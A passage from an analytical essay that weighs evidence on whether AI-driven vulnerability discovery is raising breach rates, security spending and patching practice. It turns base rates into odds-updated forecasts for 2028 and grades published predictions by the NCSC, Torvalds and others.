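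The exploit has to fit each product that runs on Java, so no single tool works everywhere. With AI, finding a flaw like this and exploiting it in a demonstration takes very little effort. Turning the demonstration into an attack that works reliably against thousands of differently configured servers still seems to take more, though Calif says AI agents built most of its product-specific exploits nearly on their own. Less than three weeks is also a short time, given that WannaCry came 59 days after the patch for EternalBlue.

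### Attacks and breaches linked to AI

The figure most often quoted for AI's share of attacks is Rapid7's 8%, but sources disagree about what it measures. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a share of tracked incidents. Rapid7's vice president for intelligence, quoted by Pogorelec, says instead that 8% of "tracked reporting" cites AI as part of an operation. A single AI-assisted attack can generate a dozen reports, so a share of reports would overstate AI's share of attacks. Investigators also usually can't tell from a victim's machines whether the attacker had help from AI, which would make the figure too low. There is no earlier figure to compare it with.

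Three official warnings are more worrying:

- On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). This ties the rise to AI directly. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen.
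- Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The link to AI is only a suspicion.
- On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). This also names AI directly, but being targeted is not the same as being breached.

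Japan's figure is the most important of these because it counts breaches. The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring. The PHP flaws can't explain it, since the 16 days ended just before the first recorded attempt to exploit them. If the 830 reports came from separate break-ins, they would be the strongest sign yet that breach rates have risen above their trend. But one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports. The regulator could settle this by publishing how many separate intrusions caused the reports, how the attackers got in, and the totals for the same weeks in earlier years.

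Other counts are less alarming. Rapid7 recorded 55 ransomware incidents at government bodies in the ten most affected countries in the third quarter, up from 48 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven.

The data on exploited flaws give a rough idea of how large a rise to expect. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability. If the number of those breaches had risen by 37%, in line with CISA's catalog, total breaches would be up by about 11% (0.31 × 0.37), and some of that increase would reflect the earlier trend. An increase of that size would be hard to see in any existing record. The calculation leaves out AI's effect on phishing and stolen passwords and assumes that each exploited flaw leads to as many breaches as before. If AI lets attackers use each flaw against more victims, as the British warning suggests, breaches could rise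 much faster than the catalog.

### Money, patches and outages

Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found, according to a CNBC report cited by Hendrix and Faler. This is expensive, but spending on contractors is the easiest kind for a company to end. The expense would last only if new models kept finding new batches of flaws.

One bank's spending doesn't represent spending by organizations in general. Gartner's September forecast for worldwide security spending in 2026 was only 1.4% higher than the forecast it made in 2025. By that measure, AI had not yet caused a surge in budgets, although the September forecast came before the PHP and Java flaws.

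The money may also not reach those who need it most. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit, is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received funding for four developers. Whether PHP gets similar support will be an early test of whether that response was exceptional.

The clearest change in practice is that software makers are fixing far more flaws. Microsoft's October total was about 14 times its average before June, and the Java patch was one of 652 fixes Oracle released in its November update. Customers' workload has grown less than the number of fixes, because a single Windows update can contain hundreds of them. Attackers had used only 3 of Microsoft's 975 September flaws, but customers can't safely ignore the rest, since an attacker with AI could turn any of those fixes into an exploit.

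A new CISA directive tells US federal agencies to prioritize patches according to risk. CISA's catalog now also marks the flaws for which, according to Rosendahl, agencies must check whether someone has already broken in. That check makes sense when attacks can begin before or soon after a patch appears, because patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. But such directives, and any shorter deadlines they set, bind only federal agencies. For organizations in general, Verizon's median of 43 days to a full fix is the baseline, and there is no comparable figure yet for 2026.

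Faster patching can also cause outages. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that rushed patches were to blame. The evidence is strongest for the NSA. According to The Record, the US Director of National Intelligence said that a software patch had disrupted the agency's internal network. But that statement doesn't show that the patch was rushed or that it fixed a flaw found by AI.

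More frequent patching is likely to cause more outages, even if nobody becomes careless. If each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something important, a company that installs ten a month has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a company that installs a hundred has a 63% chance. Companies already delay patches partly because they fear these failures, so a few famous outages could slow patching just when it needs to speed up. They could also lead to better testing, which would be more useful.

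### Provisional grades for AI

Breach rates get the grade *cannot be measured* for now, because no broad count of breaches covers the months since April. Given the official warnings, some rise in attacks is likely, and Japan's figures may show a rise in breaches. Verizon's next annual report should provide the first broad count. Breaches are often discovered late, so the early figures will be too low, and even a flat count in 2027 would be weak evidence for a grade of *none*.

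Spending is also marked *cannot be measured*. There is an earlier trend to compare against, which there wasn't for Stuxnet, so a grade should be possible once Gartner has published several years of figures under one definition.

Practice has already departed from its earlier trend, with disclosures and fixes multiplying since the spring. The change reaches almost everyone who runs software from a large maker, so *ecosystem-wide* is a reasonable label. Some parts of the change look *transient* and others *lasting*. Monthly disclosures and fixes could fall as old flaws run out, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, already sees signs of a peak. The contractors will probably leave when the backlog shrinks. Using AI to search code before release is the change most likely to last, for the same reasons that fuzzing lasted. It is cheap, it works on new code as well as old, and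 a maker that stops leaves flaws for attackers to find with the same tools.

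## Turning the base rate into a forecast

A forecast needs a question that can eventually be answered from published figures. One that matters to insurers is whether the annual probability that an organization suffers a significant incident will double between 2024 and 2028. The Cyentia Institute put that probability at 9.3% for 2024, so doubling means reaching 18.6%.

Cyentia's study is the obvious source for resolving the forecast. It comes out roughly every two years, and many incidents become public late, so the answer may not be available before 2030. Late discoveries will also raise the figure for 2024. The method can change too, since earlier editions gave both an upper and a lower estimate and the 2025 edition gives only the upper one. A fair test would therefore compare the 2024 and 2028 figures from the same edition.

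Naming the source in advance matters because other sources may disagree. Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from a large insurer, shows that US claims became much less frequent between 2020 and 2022 at businesses of all sizes, which Chubb credits to its clients' better security. Cyentia's probability rose during those years. Without a named source, a forecaster could wait until 2030 and pick whichever series better supported the forecast.

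### What the trend gives

From 2.5% in 2008, the probability grew over 16 years at an average rate of

(9.3 / 2.5)^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 8.6% a year

Four more years at that rate would bring it to 12.9% in 2028. To double in four years, it would have to grow 19% a year, which would put the 2028 figure about 44% above the trend.

Extrapolating the trend in other ways changes the forecast little. The probability was about 6.1% during the plateau of the mid-2010s. If it was still at that level in 2019, it has since grown by 8.8% a year, and at that rate it would reach 13.0% in 2028. A straight line from 2008 gives 11.0% for the same year.

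Growth of 19% a year has probably happened once before. If the probability had reached 6.1% by 2013, when the plateau began, it had grown by almost 20% a year over the previous five years. New disclosure laws probably inflated that growth, so it is a weak precedent, but a doubling wouldn't be unheard of.

The trend also depends on the client. A typical manufacturer's probability rose from about 2% to 11.2% in 15 years, growing 12% a year. If it doubled by 2028, it would be only about 26% above the trend for manufacturers.

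### Updating the base rate

The next step is to estimate the probability that AI is causing any lasting rise in breach rates. The original five cases give a starting probability of 14% if the unmeasured ones count as "not lasting", which is the better way to count them for a shift as large as a doubling.

A forecast is easiest to update with evidence when it is written as odds. A probability of 14% is about one chance in seven, or odds of 1 to 6. The forecaster multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a lasting shift is under way than if it isn't.

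Suppose that a lasting shift would have a 60% chance of producing what we saw in 2026, namely the British, Japanese and FBI reports together with few confirmed victims of the PHP and Java flaws. Without one, the chance might be 20%, since agencies often issue warnings and a short wave of attacks would look much the same at this stage. The ratio is then 3:

1/6 × 3 = 3/6, or odds of 1 to 2, which is 33%.

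Counting each of the three official reports as a separate ratio of 3 would be a mistake, because the agencies may be describing the same wave of attacks. Doing so would give a combined ratio of 27 and a probability of 82%.

Both inputs are debatable, so it helps to vary them. The starting rates below come from different ways of choosing and counting past cases.

| Starting probability | Evidence half as likely under a lasting shift | Three times likelier | Ten times likelier |
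|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 21% | 48% |
| 14% | 8% | 33% | 63% |
| 23% | 13% | 47% | 75% |
| 33% | 20% | 60% | 83% |

The middle column runs from 21% to 60%, so the choice of past cases matters about as much as anything that happened in 2026.

### From a lasting shift to a doubling

A lasting shift could be much smaller than a doubling. For ransomware, the best example of such a shift, four years of growth at 8.8% a year would have put the probability about 40% above its plateau. For a doubling by 2028, AI would have to cause a slightly larger increase than that, on top of a trend that is already rising, in less than three years from April 2026. So even if a lasting shift is under way, a doubling by then seems less likely than not, at roughly 30%.

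There is also a small chance of a doubling without a lasting shift, mostly because a wave that later fades could peak in 2028. Call that 5%. The forecast is then

0.33 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.05 ≈ 13%

If the 30% and 5% stay the same, the lowest number in the table would give 6% and the highest would give 26%. The 30% is the least certain number in the calculation, so anyone who disagrees with the result should probably question it first.

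### Spending and practice

For security spending, the question could be whether Gartner's worldwide total grows by at least 33% from 2026 to 2028, using the same definition for both years. The trend of about 10% a year would give 21% growth, so 33% growth would put 2028 spending about 10% above trend.

Heartbleed is the only measured case, and its lasting change was local. With zero ecosystem-wide changes in one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting probability of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Gartner had already expected most of 2026's growth a year earlier, which is perhaps half as likely if AI is causing a lasting surge as if it is not. That lowers the odds to 1 to 4, or 20%. Because this estimate rests on one past case, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

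Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025) reports a related prediction that cyber insurance premiums would rise 15% in 2026 as AI creates new threats. Unlike most predictions, this one has a date and a number. But premiums pay for compensation after an attack, and they can rise just because insurers charge more, so even a correct prediction would be weak evidence about security budgets.

The forecast for practice depends on whose practice it is. For software makers, the question is whether those behind the main operating systems and browsers will still routinely use AI to search their code in April 2031. The ten graded cases give a 36% chance of a lasting, ecosystem-wide change, or odds of 4 to 7. The 2026 evidence for such a change is strong. Torvalds wrote in November that AI was behind much of the latest round of Linux fixes and that "we can just take it for granted", according to Linuxiac's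 *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). If such evidence is five times as likely with a lasting change as without one, the odds rise to 20 to 7, or 74%.

Verizon reported that the median time to fix a known exploited vulnerability was 43 days in 2025. None of the ten cases is known to have made organizations patch faster permanently, which suggests a starting probability of 8% that the median will be half as long in 2028. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that probability to only 21%.

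### Published predictions

The same steps work on other people's forecasts. Four from the past two years cover most of the range of opinion. The earliest is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The others are Dontje's article for Talos, Torvalds's remarks in November, and a warning, quoted by Hendrix and Faler, from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief.

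| Who | What it predicts | By when | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | More frequent and intense threats ("almost certainly"); fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | 2027 | Incident rates flat or falling; documented advanced attacks that needed no skilled person |
| Dontje, October 2026 | Disclosures level off and decline once makers have fixed the backlog in old code | "Eventually" | Nothing, until someone adds a date |
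| Torvalds, November 2026 | The tide "may" be starting to turn in Linux | No date | Linux flaws per release still rising in late 2027 |
| Clinton, November 2026 | A "vulnerability tsunami", with too little time to patch critical infrastructure | "Just a few months" | No jump in disclosures or in breaches of critical infrastructure by mid-2027 |

The first half of the NCSC's prediction, "more", was likely to come true with or without AI, because the risk of an incident was already growing by nearly 9% a year. In January 2024, the agency had similarly predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Ransomware attacks rose in 2025 while payments fell, but nobody has shown how much of either change was due to AI.

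The prediction about fully automated attacks is more useful because it could have turned out right or wrong. Even so, one such attack wouldn't prove the agency wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The fair test is to collect many of the agency's "unlikely" judgments and count how often the events occurred.

### Has the flood of disclosures peaked?

Torvalds was more cautious than the headline Hendrix and Faler cite, in which he "sees signs" that the flood has peaked. According to Linuxiac, he was passing on good news about one part of the kernel, BPF, where fixes were outpacing new bug reports. He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. A shrinking backlog also means only that developers are fixing flaws faster than others report them, not that people are finding fewer.

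One way to check is to count published flaws per kernel release. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the count was approaching 2,000. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes another, less hopeful reviewer as saying "we're only at the start of this", but that complaint was about time wasted on poor AI-written patches, which is a separate problem.

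In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Tony Anscombe of the antivirus firm ESET also suggests that discoveries could peak once AI has searched the old code, though he says this may be "misplaced optimism".

His own article contains a reason to doubt that the peak is near. A team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with AI models older than Mythos and found around 300 flaws. A better workflow raised that to around 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. The count rose because the methods improved. If each improvement keeps finding hundreds more flaws, the old code still has many left to find.

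Yearly CVE forecasts from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, can put dates on this prediction. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reports that the February forecast had a median of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. FIRST made these forecasts before Mythos Preview, so they are a reasonable guess at what the counts would be without the flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. If AI has mostly been clearing a backlog, the 2028 total should be falling back towards 53,289. If it is higher than the 2027 total, the count had not peaked by 2027.

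FIRST's recent record also shows that a forecast based on a past trend can be badly wrong when the trend breaks, and that applies to the 13% too. In 2025 the CVE count finished at 49,972, reaching the top of FIRST's range only on the last day of the year (Computer Weekly, 2026). FIRST then widened its range for 2026, forecasting 59,427 CVEs with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). By June it expected about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The count passed 100,000 in mid-November, and at September's pace of about 500 a day it would end the year near 124,000, above the widened interval.

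### Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. In a typical miss, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

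Forecasters have also underestimated AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The estimate was later revised to 75%. Todd also found company leaders slightly too optimistic, because things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Clinton's "few months", stretched in the same way, would run to around the end of 2027.

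Todd's review is a good reason to expect more capable attack tools in 2028 than most people do now. If the chance that a lasting shift is big enough therefore rises from 30% to 45%, the forecast probability of a doubling rises from 13% to 18%. A smaller increase, to about 15%, seems fair because the review covers forecasts of what AI can do, while the question is about what happens to organizations.

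Those two can come apart. Roughly,

incidents = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds

If 100 gangs each make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% of those attempts succeed, there are 1,000 incidents a year. If AI triples the number of attempts but quicker patching halves the success rate, there are 1,500. A forecaster who predicted the tripling correctly but ignored the patching would have said 3,000. Capability tests don't measure how many criminals get access to the best models, whether their victims will pay, or how defenders respond.

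Todd's review gives an example of this gap. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, but they underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance.

There is very little evidence of how accurate forecasts of harm itself have been. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community put the chance at 1%, and the event didn't happen. That outcome was 99% likely if the true chance was 1% and 90% likely if it was 10%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

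Other forecasts cover too long a period to help an insurer plan for 2028. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while superforecasters gave 70%.

Past cases are least useful for forecasting the worst outcomes. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that cuts power to about 100 million people for a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any grid attack so far. We would expect to have seen no attacks of that size whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

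AI systems may soon help with some of this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. We don't yet know whether they can handle conditional questions, and many security questions are conditional, such as how breach rates would change if models like Mythos became freely available.

### Common mistakes

Four mistakes come up again and again in forecasts about AI and security, and each is fairly easy to spot:

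- Counting disclosures as harm. The forecast cites the number of CVEs and then draws a conclusion about breaches, with no figure for victims in between. In 2026, disclosures ran far ahead of their trend, while additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws stayed close to theirs.
- Ignoring the trend. The prediction is that attacks will "increase", or the comparison is with a single earlier year. If the probability of an incident reaches 12% in 2028, someone will probably blame AI for the rise of almost a third since 2024, although that would be slightly below the old trend.
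- Reading quiet as safety. The forecast treats a lack of known victims as a lack of victims, and doesn't ask who would have noticed. It would be easy to make this mistake with the PHP flaws.
- Giving no date. Words like "eventually" and "soon" are the usual sign. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a better model. It specifies the type of attacker, the target and a deadline of July 1, 2026, though people could still argue over "significant". The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) does well on this point too. It predicts that an AI-led attack will steal a closed AI model's complete weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and its publisher will grade that prediction in 2027.
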